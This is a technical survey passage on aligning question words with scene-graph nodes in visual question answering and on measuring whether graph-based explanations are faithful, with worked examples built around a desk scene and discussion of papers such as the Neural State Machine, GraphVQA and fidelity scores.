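Zhao and Liu (2026), in *A Principled Optimal Transport Framework for Frame Selection in Long Video Understanding*, relax the constraint instead:

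$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,c_{ij} - \varepsilon H(T) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(T^\top \mathbf{1}\,\|\,b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T\mathbf{1} = a$$

Each source of evidence $i$ must distribute all of its weight $a_i$. The frames' totals, $T^\top \mathbf{1}$, can differ from their default shares $b$, with a penalty that grows with $\gamma$. The entropy term $H$ spreads the weights. With one source and equal default shares, the solution is the softmax used above, with $\tau = \varepsilon + \gamma$.

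The sources here are three scores for each frame: its similarity to the question, its estimated usefulness for answering, and its difference from the previous frame. The plan can therefore show which kind of evidence favoured a frame, but not which word did. A later step also favours frames that are spread out in time, so a frame may be included partly because of its position.

### The syntactic hypergraph for video questions

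Matching single words can go wrong when a phrase identifies the object. For "What is the girl in green sitting on?", the word "green" may match a green painting on the wall. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Semantic Composition with Syntactic Hypergraph for Video Question Answering*, therefore match groups of words. Each group is one edge of the hypergraph, or hyperedge, and comes from the question's dependency tree:

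1. Each word with nothing beneath it in the tree becomes a hyperedge by itself.
2. Each other word forms one hyperedge with each branch beneath it. In the tree that the paper draws, "girl" gives {girl, in, green} and {girl, sitting, on}.
3. The word and all its branches together form a larger hyperedge, {girl, in, green, sitting, on}.

The next step gives each hyperedge a vector. If $Q$ contains the word vectors, $H$ has a 1 wherever a word belongs to a hyperedge, and $D_e$ holds the number of words in each hyperedge, then

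$$X = D_e^{-1} H^\top Q W$$

Each hyperedge's initial vector is the average of its word vectors, multiplied by a trained matrix $W$. The average ignores word order, so the hyperedges for the full phrases "the cup to the left of the laptop" and "the laptop to the left of the cup" have the same initial vector. Only the smaller hyperedges, such as the one for "left of the laptop", differ.

On the video side, one network produces a vector for each frame's appearance, and another produces a vector for each clip's motion. Trained matrices convert the hyperedge and video vectors to a common space, where the matching cost for each pair is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Optimal transport then gives one plan between hyperedges and frames and another between hyperedges and clips. The model uses these plans to add video information to the hyperedges and question information to the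 video. It passes the updated hyperedges back to the words, can repeat the process, and then pools everything to predict an answer. Because each frame has a single vector, "girl in green" can match a frame but not a particular girl within it.

The model scored 40.3% on MSVD-QA and 37.1% on MSRVTT-QA, two sets of questions about short videos. A version that used the language model BERT instead of the hypergraph scored 38.7% and 36.1%. Replacing the hyperedges with single words, or transport with dot products, also lowered accuracy on both sets.

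The published equations don't support Xu and colleagues' explanation that transport helps because its sparse plan filters out irrelevant frames. The algorithm gives every frame the same total weight, so with 16 frames no entry in the plan can exceed 1/16. The model then applies a softmax to each row of the plan before using it. Since $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{1/16} \approx 1.06$, the best-matched frame gets at most about 6% more weight than a frame with no match. If the code follows the equations, the softmax almost completely flattens the sparse plan pictured in the paper before the model uses it.

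Later work has moved away from parsing the question into hyperedges. In *Learning Situation Hyper-Graphs for Video Question Answering*, Khan, Kuehne and colleagues (2023) build the hypergraph from the video, so that an action such as drinking from a bottle joins several objects and relations. During training, their program finds the one-to-one matching with the least total mismatch between predicted and annotated actions and relations. This hard matching doesn't involve the question, which interacts with the predicted graph only through soft attention.

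*Aggregating Visual Information with Optimal Transport for VideoLM Token Compression* (2026) also uses optimal transport, but to compress video by merging visual features into a smaller set. Its transport plan therefore links visual features to other visual features rather than words to objects. The question changes the cost of merging those features.

*MIRROR* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) applies the Gromov-Wasserstein idea to multimodal language models. It uses the model's attention from words to image patches as a fixed matching, then trains the distance between two patches to resemble the weighted average distance between the words that attend to them. These distances come from attention averaged over both directions, so this objective, too, can't distinguish "left of" from "right of".

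### Joining graphs and contrastive training

Another way to align two graphs is to join them into one. Wang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2022), in *VQA-GNN*, combine a scene graph with part of the ConceptNet knowledge graph. A node that represents the question and a candidate answer connects to both graphs, and message passing carries information between them. The researchers compared three designs on VCR, a set of multiple-choice questions about film scenes:

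| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| one network, with direct edges between matching visual and concept nodes | 70.6% |
| one network, graphs joined only through the question node | 73.0% |
| a separate network for each graph, joined through the question node | 75.1% |

A direct edge between the bottle in the picture and the concept "bottle" is a hard match that a reader could check, but adding such edges lowered accuracy. The researchers think this happened because the two nodes' vectors come from different sources and combine poorly. In the most accurate design, information about the bottle reaches the concept only through the question node, where it mixes with information about everything else, so a reader can no longer trace the match.

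The question node's connections still affected performance. On GQA, letting information flow both ways between the question and the graphs gave 90.3%, compared with 86.3% for one direction.

*Multimodal Graph Transformer for Multimodal Question Answering* (He and Wang, 2023) uses graphs to restrict attention among words and among image patches. It doesn't restrict attention between words and patches, so the graphs don't determine which words match which patches.

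Contrastive training brings the vectors of matching items together and pushes others apart. Dai, Han and Liu (2025), in *Graph-Based Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Chart Question Answering*, build a visual and a textual graph of each chart. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the vectors of the same object in the two graphs, such as a bar's appearance and its label, the training loss in its usual form is

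$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\theta(u_i, v_i)/\tau}}{e^{\theta(u_i, v_i)/\tau} + \sum_{k \ne i} e^{\theta(u_i, v_k)/\tau}}$$

where $\theta$ measures similarity. The loss is small when a bar's visual vector is much closer to its own text vector than to those of other objects. Both vectors come from the same detected object, so the program knows the correct matches from the start and doesn't have to find them.

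The tests don't isolate the value of this alignment, because Dai and colleagues didn't report results with only the loss between the graphs removed. On the ChartQA benchmark, the model UniChart scored 67.4% with both graphs and 66.8% with only the visual graph. VL-T5 did worse with both (63.6%) than with only the visual graph (65.0%), perhaps because of errors in the detected labels. Adding a similar loss *within* each graph lowered both models' scores.

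Other systems apply contrastive training to larger units. *Cross-modal Causal Relation Alignment for Video Question Grounding* (2025) contrasts a video's question and answer with those of other videos. *Learning to Evolve Scenes* (2026) turns a sequence of scene graphs into one vector and trains it to match a description of the activity. A high similarity between a graph vector and a text vector can show that the two belong together, but not which node matches which word.

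### When an alignment explains an answer

An alignment is most informative when the program has to commit to particular matches and choose the answer from them. Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, do this for questions about text. They divide the question and the passage into predicates (mostly verbs) and arguments (such as people and dates), which become the nodes of two graphs. Each question node $q_i$ must match exactly one passage node $c_{a_i}$, and neighbouring question nodes must match passage nodes at most three edges apart. The program searches for the alignment $a$ with the highest total score,

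$$f(a) = \sum_i S(q_i, c_{a_i})$$

The passage node that matches the question phrase, such as "what day", locates the answer.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is about the day of Super Bowl 50, but the passage includes a misleading sentence about a "Champ Bowl" on another date. The program can only choose the wrong date by matching "Super Bowl 50" to "Champ Bowl". That match has its own score, so a reader can see which part of the reasoning failed. If a similar system answered "blue" to the desk question, its alignment might show "left of" matched to "right of".

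Soft weights rarely isolate an error in this way. In *Core-to-Global Reasoning for Compositional Visual Question Answering*, Zhou, Luo and Jiang (2025) compute soft weights between question words and features of objects, attributes and relations. They add up each feature's weights over all the words and keep the features with the highest totals. This selection, combined with filtering of the question and image features, raised accuracy on GQA from 68.0% to 70.8%. But the total no longer shows which word a feature matched, and the model still receives features of the whole image.

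Explicit matches also let researchers forbid a particular error. When Chen and Durrett allowed names to match only the same names, the F-score on misleading passages rose by 8.6 points to 71.4, but the system answered only 60% of the questions. A more flexible rule, which rejected answers whose weakest match scored far below the best available match, did better while answering the same share of questions.

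Even without these rules, the system scored 50.5 on the misleading examples, compared with 39.2 for a standard BERT model. On ordinary passages it scored lower than BERT, 84.5 to 87.8.

The explanation is still incomplete. BERT processes the whole question and passage before scoring any pair, so the score for "Super Bowl 50" and "Champ Bowl" may depend on words elsewhere in the text. A second BERT model then extracts the final answer from the whole sentence containing the matched node. The choice of sentence depends on the alignment, as the second premise requires, but the answer's wording can depend on parts of the sentence that the alignment leaves out.

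## Reasoning over a graph

Matching the word "laptop" to the laptop in the graph doesn't yet answer the desk question. A system still has to get from the laptop to the red cup, and from the cup to its colour. It can move attention from node to node, pass messages between nodes, or run a program of small operations. (Networks that must select a subgraph, and language models that read the graph as text, work differently.)

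Each approach gives a reader something to follow, such as a path or a list of steps. These systems usually display a node's label but compute with its vector, which can contain more information than the label. This casts doubt on the fourth premise, that a label has the same meaning in the model's computation as it has for the reader.

In the desk graph, the "left of" edge runs from the red cup to the laptop, but answering the question requires going from the laptop to the cup. The examples below therefore assume that the graph also contains the reverse of every edge.

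### Moving attention from node to node

*Learning by Abstraction* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) introduced the Neural State Machine, which predicts a scene graph from the image and gives each node a vector for each property, such as identity or colour. The model also converts the question into a series of instructions, each a weighted blend of the question's words. Attention starts evenly spread over the nodes, and each instruction shifts it.

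Let $p_i(s)$ be the attention on node $s$ before instruction $i$. The relevance of a node to the instruction is $\gamma_i(s)$, and that of an edge is $\gamma_i(s',s)$. A number $r'_i$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the instruction concerns a relation. The update is

$$p^{\text{node}}_{i+1}(s) = \operatorname{softmax}_s\big(W_s\,\gamma_i(s)\big)$$

$$p^{\text{edge}}_{i+1}(s) = \operatorname{softmax}_s\Big(W_r \sum_{(s',s)\in E} p_i(s')\,\gamma_i(s',s)\Big)$$

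$$p_{i+1} = r'_i\,p^{\text{edge}}_{i+1} + (1-r'_i)\,p^{\text{node}}_{i+1}$$

The relevances are vectors in the real network, but here they are made-up single numbers, and both trained weights, $W_s$ and $W_r$, equal 5.

1. The first instruction is "laptop", with $r' = 0$. The laptop has a relevance of 0.9 and every other node 0.1. The laptop's attention rises to $e^{4.5}/(e^{4.5} + 5e^{0.5})$, or 91.6%.
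2. The second instruction blends "left of" with "cup", with $r' = 0.8$. The edge from the laptop to the red cup has a relevance of 0.9, the edge from the laptop to the blue cup 0.1, and all other edges 0. Both cups have a node relevance of 0.9, and the other nodes 0.1.

| Node | Start | After step 1 | Step 2, edge part | Step 2, node part | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cup | 16.7% | 1.7% | 91.7% | 48.2% | **83.0%** |
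| blue cup | 16.7% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 48.2% | 11.5% |
| laptop | 16.7% | 91.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| desk, woman, phone (each) | 16.7% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The node part of the formula does not depend on where attention was before. If "cup" were a separate third instruction with $r' = 0$, attention would divide equally between the two cups, and the result of the "left of" step would be lost.

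To answer, the network averages the nodes' colour vectors, weighted by the final attention, and passes the result to a classifier along with a vector for the whole question. A reader would see a heat map that is bright over the red cup, but the classifier would receive a blend that is 83% red cup and 11.5% blue cup, plus a question vector that might be enough to produce "red" by itself.

The Neural State Machine scored 63.2% on GQA, ahead of 60.3% for the next-best single model at the time. Hudson and Manning also trained it without any questions about food or animals, then tested it only on those questions. It scored 40.2%, compared with 31.1% for their earlier network, which used no graph.

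*Graphhopper* (Koner, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces attention spread over the graph with a single path through it. Attributes are nodes too, so a path can end at "red". The path starts at an extra node connected to all the others, and for most questions it has four steps. For the desk question, it could go to the laptop, then to the red cup, then to "red", and stay there for the last step. A network chooses each step based on the question and the path so far. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the last node is the answer and 0 otherwise.

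The last node is the answer, so the path always leads to the answer given. But a walk that went straight to "red" and stayed there would earn the same reward as one that passed through the laptop. In a similar example from the paper, the question is whether the pepper and "the vegetable to the right of the ice cube" are both green. The displayed path visits "green", the pepper, "green" again and the vegetable, then ends at "yes" without visiting the ice cube.

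That omission is harmless if the picture contains only one vegetable. If it contains several, the information about the ice cube must have come from the nodes' vectors. Before the walk starts, a graph neural network mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours, which makes two nodes with the same label distinguishable. Koner and colleagues suggest that this helps the system find the right node for complex questions. Because of this mixing, the choice between two nodes labelled "vegetable" can also depend on nodes that the path leaves out, which contradicts the third premise.

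Graphhopper scored 92.3% on GQA with annotated graphs and 56.7% with predicted ones. With annotated objects and attributes but predicted relations, it scored 81.4%, so most of the loss came from errors about objects and attributes. The paper also reports a large lead over the Neural State Machine, but this is little evidence of which method is better. Its re-implementation of that system scored only about 35%, far below the original's 63.2% and below the 41% that a network can get from GQA's questions alone.

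### Message passing guided by the question

Liang, Jiang and Liu (2021), in *GraphVQA*, let every node update at once. Their network converts the question into five instruction vectors, one for each layer of message passing. Before layer $L$, it attaches instruction $q^{(L)}$ to every node vector $h$ and edge vector $e$. In the most accurate version, each node then weights its neighbours by attention:

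$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\,\mathrm{MLP}\big([h_i; q^{(L)}],\,[h_j; q^{(L)}],\,[e_{ij}; q^{(L)}]\big)$$

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W\,[h_j; q^{(L)}]\Big)$$

Here MLP is a small trained network, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. In the desk question, the first instruction might make both cups take most of their update from the laptop. The second could strengthen the message along the "left of" edge, and a later one could give more weight to the red cup's colour. Finally, the network pools all the node vectors and predicts the answer from the pooled result and a question vector.

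Liang and colleagues write that the intermediate states reflect the model's reasoning. But training checks only the final answer, so the first instruction doesn't have to concern the laptop. A heat map of the attention weights could show the laptop, then the red cup, even though the pooled vector also included information about the blue cup and the desk.

This method scored 94.8% on GQA's annotated graphs, far more than a network can get from the questions alone or from the graphs alone (19.6%). This is good evidence that its answers depended on both. But the comparison tests the whole graph, so it doesn't show that the answers depended on any particular path through it. The instructions also mattered, since a simpler version scored 90.2% with them and a similar network scored 85.7% without them.

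Message passing can spread information far across a graph. *GHR-VQA*, which combines frame graphs into a hierarchy, links people across frames so that each person is two steps from any other node. After its two layers of message passing, a node labelled "person" in one frame can contain information about an object in a different frame.

### Running a program

Shi, Zhang and Li (2018), in *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs*, answer questions with a program built from a few operations, which they call Explainable Neural Modules (XNM). Suppose that every weight is exactly 0 or 1. The desk question then takes five steps:

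1. AttendNode["laptop"] gives each node $i$ a weight $a_i$, which is 1 for the laptop and 0 for the rest.
2. AttendEdge["left of"] gives the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ a weight $W_{ij}$. Of the edges that leave the laptop, only the one to the red cup gets a weight of 1.
3. Transfer moves the weights along the edges, $a' = \operatorname{norm}(W^\top a)$, where norm keeps them between 0 and 1. The red cup now has a weight of 1.
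4. AttendNode["cup"] gives both cups a weight of 1, and And takes the smaller of each node's two weights. The red cup keeps $\min(1,1) = 1$, and the blue cup gets $\min(0,1) = 0$.
5. Describe["colour"] averages the vectors of the nodes by weight, $\bar{v} = \sum_i a_i v_i / \sum_i a_i$, and multiplies the result by a matrix that extracts colour. A classifier converts this into "red".

Unlike the node part of the Neural State Machine's update, the And step preserves the earlier result.

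The reader sees the program and the weights after each step. How closely these match the computation depends on what the node vectors contain. With true labels and correct programs, XNM scored 100% on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. With visual feature vectors, it scored 97.9%. It scored 67.5% on photographs from VQA 2.0, but that version also added a question vector just before the answer, so the answer could partly bypass the program.

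### A node's label and its vector

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates a node's label from its vector. In the training images, every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. A second set of test images swapped the two groups of colours.

| Node vectors built from | Same colours as in training | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| true labels | 100% | 100% |
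| visual features | 98.3% | 72.2% |

When the network used visual features, it often classified an object as a cube or a cylinder by its colour, so it failed to recognise purple cubes as cubes. The program still contained the step AttendNode["cube"], which a reader would take to mean a shape. The version with true labels avoided this confusion because it stored colour and shape in separate parts of each vector. On the original colours, both versions would usually have given the same answer with the same program.

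Similarly, suppose two models correctly answer "red" to the desk question and display the same path as their explanation, from the laptop to the red cup. In model A, the cup's vector contains only "cup" and "red", and the model reads the colour from it. In model B, message passing has added "laptop" to the cup's vector. Most cups beside laptops in B's training data were red, so B has learned to answer "red" whenever a cup's vector contains "laptop".

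If we paint the cup green and change nothing else, both models still go from the laptop to the same cup, but A answers "green" and B answers "red". In B, the node labelled "red cup" indicated only that a laptop was nearby.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls errors of this kind reasoning shortcuts. In its example, a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and its training checks only whether it stops. The model can learn to activate "red light" for pedestrians too and still make every decision correctly. Its explanation for stopping in front of a pedestrian would then be a red light that doesn't exist. If a new rule let the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrians were present, it might drive on with people in the road.

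Marconato and colleagues note that these shortcuts arise when training doesn't supervise the concepts directly. Scene-graph detectors learn from labelled objects, which makes the displayed labels more reliable. But in Graphhopper and GraphVQA, only the correctness of the final answer shapes the vectors that message passing produces.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) directly tested whether the steps of a program do what their names suggest. Its networks run programs similar to XNM's, but over image regions instead of a graph. The task was to decide whether a sentence about two photographs was true. For 536 examples, experts marked the regions that each step should select, such as every dog for find["dogs"]. The F-score below measures how well the steps matched these marks. The paper calls this score faithfulness, but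 it is closer to a test of the fourth premise.

| Version | Accuracy | F-score of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| counting step also receives visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| counting step only adds up weights | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| most faithful version | 68.7% | 0.47 |
| highest possible with the detected regions | – | 0.89 |

The most accurate version had the least trustworthy steps. When the counting step received visual features, it could do the work of the other steps. In one example, it correctly counted three objects even though the find step had given meaningless weights to most regions.

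Contextual word vectors caused a further problem. The vector for "car" in "red car" may also contain "red", so find["car"] may select only the red cars, leaving nothing for filter["red"] to remove. The most faithful version removed this context, used a simpler counting step, and trained the find and filter steps on labelled objects. Its F-score was still only about half the maximum.

More faithful steps didn't help the network with new kinds of sentences about photographs, and the least faithful version tended to do best. But in a similar test on text, supervising the steps raised the F-score for answers to new kinds of questions from 32.3 to 78.3.

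Research on concept bottleneck models offers ways to measure the extra content of a vector. These models first predict a list of named concepts and then predict the answer from them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Leakage occurs when the model's representation $\hat{C}_i$ of a concept reveals more about the answer $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does. The Neural State Machine is open to leakage because it builds its vectors from the detector's probabilities. An object that is 90% likely to be a cup and one that is 60% likely to be a cup can both appear as "cup", but their vectors differ, and the classifier can use the difference.

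*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that accuracy alone doesn't reveal leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) therefore replaces a model's own concept values with standard values for the true labels. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on other information in its original values. This test found no sign of leakage in one model and strong leakage in another. An equivalent test for the desk graph would replace the red cup's vector with the average for all red cups, then check whether the answer was still "red".

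### Recent systems

Newer work still walks through a graph, but the edges may no longer represent relations. *Learning to Walk the Right Paths* (Li, Jia and Zheng, 2026) adds graph layers to an existing vision-language model. The resulting system, TaRGo, scores paths of up to six steps and keeps the best five. Its starting graph links image regions by similarity and words by grammar. For datasets without scene graphs, it also adds edges based on saliency maps (heat maps over the image). An edge between the two cups might therefore mean only that they look alike. For GQA, however, annotated relations supply the initial edge features.

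TaRGo scored 62.8% on GQA, and still scored 60.7% with 90% of its edges randomly removed. Li and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It also suggests that most answers didn't depend on any particular edge, which weakens the case for displaying a path as the reason for an answer. They measure interpretability by how well saliency maps overlap with the correct objects. This can show that the model used the right part of the image, but not that it used the displayed path.

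*VISPATH* (2026) follows paths through a knowledge graph that includes images. At each step, a vision-language model specifies the type of link to follow next, and the program keeps the best-matching paths. The answer must be an entity on one of these paths, as in Graphhopper. But the model also receives the image at every step, so its choices can depend on details missing from the graph's edges.

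Recent programs often call large pretrained models. The programs in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) can call a complete VQA model as a single step, and the trace doesn't show that model's reasoning. The paper's method also trains the pretrained models on the final answers, which could lead one step to do another's work, as in Subramanian's tests. *VIRO* (2026) instead adds a check to each step and stops if nothing passes. In a photograph with no laptop, a search for "the cup to the left of the laptop" should stop when no laptop is found instead of returning some other cup.

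*WINE* (2026) runs a program while some attributes are still uncertain. It tries the alternative values and uses agreement between the answers to decide when to stop examining the image. For the desk question, it wouldn't need to determine the blue cup's colour, because every possible colour leads to "red". It therefore checks part of the third premise as it answers, at least for the values it considers.

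A trace matches the computation most closely when a program uses only the recorded facts. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026) uses a fixed set of rules to answer the questions about driving scenes that the rules can handle, and a language model to answer the rest. The rules can't use anything hidden in a node's vector. If a detector mistook a cube for a cylinder because of its colour, the graph would contain a false label, which a reader could check against the image. A rule might define "left of" from the camera's viewpoint when the reader assumes the driver's, but the reader could see this in the rule.

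## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the model's answer depended on. Checking a graph and a set of rules against a photograph doesn't measure faithfulness, because the answer may not have come from them. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with groundedness, plausibility and usefulness. Groundedness is whether the explanation is true of the input, and plausibility is how well it convinces people. Usefulness is how much it helps a person with a task, such as predicting when the model will be wrong.

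A network can output "red" for every cup because most cups in its training data were red. If it displays (red cup, left of, laptop) as its explanation, that explanation is grounded and plausible but unfaithful, because the answer did not depend on the color of the cup in the image.

An explanation can also be faithful but not grounded. If the graph swaps the two cups' positions, a network that uses the graph properly will answer "blue" and display (blue cup, left of, laptop). This triple is the real reason for the answer, but it describes the photograph incorrectly.

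A faithful explanation can be implausible. If a network asked about a cup's colour answers "red" whenever the graph contains a laptop, the faithful explanation is the laptop alone, which few readers would accept as a reason. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey, states that an explanation should identify features important "for the model, not our humans".

How useful an explanation is depends on the task. Someone who only wants to check the answer can use (red cup, left of, laptop) to find the right cup in the photograph, even if that triple had no effect on the network's answer. But if every node slightly affects the answer, the faithful explanation is the whole desk graph, which is little help in predicting the network's answer about another photograph.

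### Scores for sufficiency and necessity

Most tests of faithfulness change part of the input and record whether the answer changes. (Researchers apply the same idea to the subgraphs of VQA systems and, by editing images, to vision-language models.) Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, define two scores for a subgraph $R$ that explains the answer $g(G)$ of a network $g$ about a graph $G$:

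$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \exp\left(-\mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}[\Delta(G,G')]\right)$$

$$\mathrm{Nec}(R) = 1 - \exp\left(-\mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}[\Delta(G,G')]\right)$$

Here $\Delta(G,G')$ is 1 if the network gives different answers for $G$ and the changed graph $G'$, and 0 otherwise. Each expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is therefore the share of changed graphs that get a different answer. For sufficiency, the changed graphs come from $p_R$, which keeps $R$ and alters the rest. For necessity, they come from $p_C$, which keeps the rest and alters $R$. The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either one is low:

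$$\mathrm{Faith}(R) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Suf}(R)\,\mathrm{Nec}(R)}{\mathrm{Suf}(R)+\mathrm{Nec}(R)}$$

Suppose that four networks all answer "red" and display the red cup, the laptop and the edge between them. The first two columns of figures are made up:

| Network | Answer changes when the rest changes | Answer changes when the displayed part changes | Suf | Nec | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
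| uses only the displayed part | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| usually finds the cup to the left of the laptop | 10% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| reports whichever cup is not blue | 40% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| always answers "red" | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

According to the paper, necessity is 1 when every change to $R$ changes the answer, but the formula gives $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. Sufficiency can't fall below $1/e$, or about 0.37. The highest possible faithfulness is therefore about 0.77 rather than 1, so a score of 0.68 is better than it looks.

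### The older fidelity scores

Each fidelity score uses one fixed change instead of many sampled ones. Fidelity+ is the drop in the network's confidence in its answer after deleting the explanation, and fidelity− is the drop after deleting everything else. Another version measures the drop in correct answers instead of confidence. A high fidelity+ indicates that the explanation is necessary for the answer, and a low fidelity− indicates that it is sufficient. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that both scores are special cases of a more general form of the definitions above, in which $\Delta$ can be a difference in probability.

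Suppose the network gives "red" a probability of 0.90 with the full desk graph, 0.30 without the explanation and 0.85 with only the explanation. Fidelity+ is then 0.60 and fidelity− is 0.05. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a formula that combines them, known as the characterization score:

$$\frac{2 \times \mathrm{Fid}^{+} \times (1-\mathrm{Fid}^{-})}{\mathrm{Fid}^{+} + (1-\mathrm{Fid}^{-})} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.95}{0.60 + 0.95} = 0.74$$

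Putting the same two differences into the exponential formulas gives a sufficiency of 0.95, a necessity of 0.45 and a faithfulness of 0.61. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the underlying tests are the same.

### Why the smallest explanation can score zero

A self-explainable graph neural network has one part that selects a subgraph and another that predicts the answer from it. Training usually favours small subgraphs. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that if the network is always right and its selection is all-or-nothing, several common training objectives reach their minimum exactly when it selects the smallest subgraph that gives the same answer. The published version of the paper calls such subgraphs minimal explanations.

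They also prove that a minimal explanation can have zero faithfulness. Their example is a network that answers "yes" if a graph has at least one edge. The desk graph gives a similar case with the question "Is anything on the desk?", where the edges from the red cup, the blue cup and the laptop all support the answer "yes". The edge (red cup, on, desk) is enough by itself, so it is a minimal explanation with a sufficiency of 1. But the answer is still "yes" after deleting it, because the other two edges remain, so necessity and the harmonic mean are both 0.

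Displaying all three edges gives a better score, but the size of the improvement depends on how the test deletes edges. If the test always deletes all three, necessity is 0.63 and faithfulness is 0.77. If it deletes each edge with probability one half, all three disappear in only one case in eight, so necessity is 0.12 and faithfulness is 0.21.

The score of zero is correct in that the answer didn't depend on that particular edge. But a network that answers "yes" to everything would also score zero, so the score doesn't distinguish a real but replaceable reason from no reason at all. Deleting the other two edges first, and then the displayed one, would distinguish the two cases.

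Minimal explanations can also hide which rule a network follows. The single edge (woman, holding, phone) is a smallest subgraph that gives "yes" for each of two questions, "Is any object related to another?" and "Is every object related to another?" A reader who saw only that edge couldn't tell which question the network had answered.

### How faithful are self-explainable networks?

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested four self-explainable networks on four datasets, two of chemical compounds and two of artificial graphs. They also scored random subgraphs of the same size as the explanations. They excluded one network's scores on the artificial graphs because it performed too poorly, leaving 14 combinations of network and dataset.

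In this version of the scores, fidelity is the share of graphs where deletion changed whether the answer was correct. On average, the random subgraph did at least as well as the explanation in seven of the 14 combinations for fidelity+ and in three for fidelity−. The table shows some of the contrasts.

| Network and task | Accuracy | Fidelity−, explanation | Fidelity−, random | Fidelity+, explanation | Fidelity+, random |
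|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, can a compound enter the brain? | 86% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GISST, same task | 87% | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| PIGNN+P, does the graph contain a house shape or a ring? | 100% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| PIGNN+T, same task | 98% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

In the third row, the network was always right, but deleting its explanations almost never affected its answers. The same network had the best scores on the brain task, so a good result on one dataset doesn't guarantee faithfulness on another.

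Christiansen and colleagues conclude that these networks are better at giving necessary explanations than sufficient ones. But by the paper's own definitions, the scores suggest the opposite, because the networks did better on fidelity−, which measures sufficiency. Some of the networks compare the input with learned examples. Converting that comparison into a subgraph is inexact, which the researchers suggest may cause part of the problem.

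### Inputs the model never met

If a test deletes the laptop from the desk graph, the question still refers to "the cup to the left of the laptop". A network trained only on questions that fit their graphs has had no training on such inputs. Its answer might change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the answer "red" did not depend on the laptop. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to deletion tests in general and discusses three ways of dealing with it.

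One way to measure faithfulness is to retrain the model on inputs with the explanation removed. This requires a new model for every explanation method, and the shape of the gap left behind can reveal the answer. Another way is to delete only a random share of the explanation or of the rest of the input, so that the input changes less. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proposed this method and found that the original fidelity+ could be badly misleading. On one set of artificial graphs, fidelity+ was highest when half of the edges in the correct explanation were missing.

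Zheng and colleagues' method, F-Fidelity, first fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a set limit. The test then never deletes more than that limit. If the limit is 10% and an input has 200 parts, the test deletes at most 20 of them, even if the explanation has 80. To check the method, they degraded existing explanation methods by known amounts, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier scores did.

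This is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort the older scores. But the new score describes the fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different evidence than the original model does. The method also suits large inputs better than small graphs, since a 10% limit would rule out deleting even one of the desk graph's six nodes.

### Different changes, different rankings

For the network that reports the colour of whichever cup is not blue, the test result depends on the type of change. Deleting the blue cup leaves the answer "red", so the explanation seems sufficient, but recolouring that cup white can change the answer, so the explanation fails.

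Azzolin, Longa and colleagues proved that changing the type of perturbation can alter a score by up to the full range of its scale. They also compared the sufficiency of explanations from three networks under two tests. One deleted random edges outside the explanation, and the other could also replace everything outside it with material from another graph.

| Network | Familiar graphs, replace or delete | Familiar graphs, delete only | New kinds of graph, replace or delete | New kinds of graph, delete only |
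|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | **81** | 82 | 83 | **88** |
| GSAT | 78 | **84** | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | **85** | 86 |

The highest-scoring network changed in both settings. But the leads were only two or three points, and some scores varied by more than that between training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the table. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that we can't interpret a faithfulness score unless we know which perturbations it uses.

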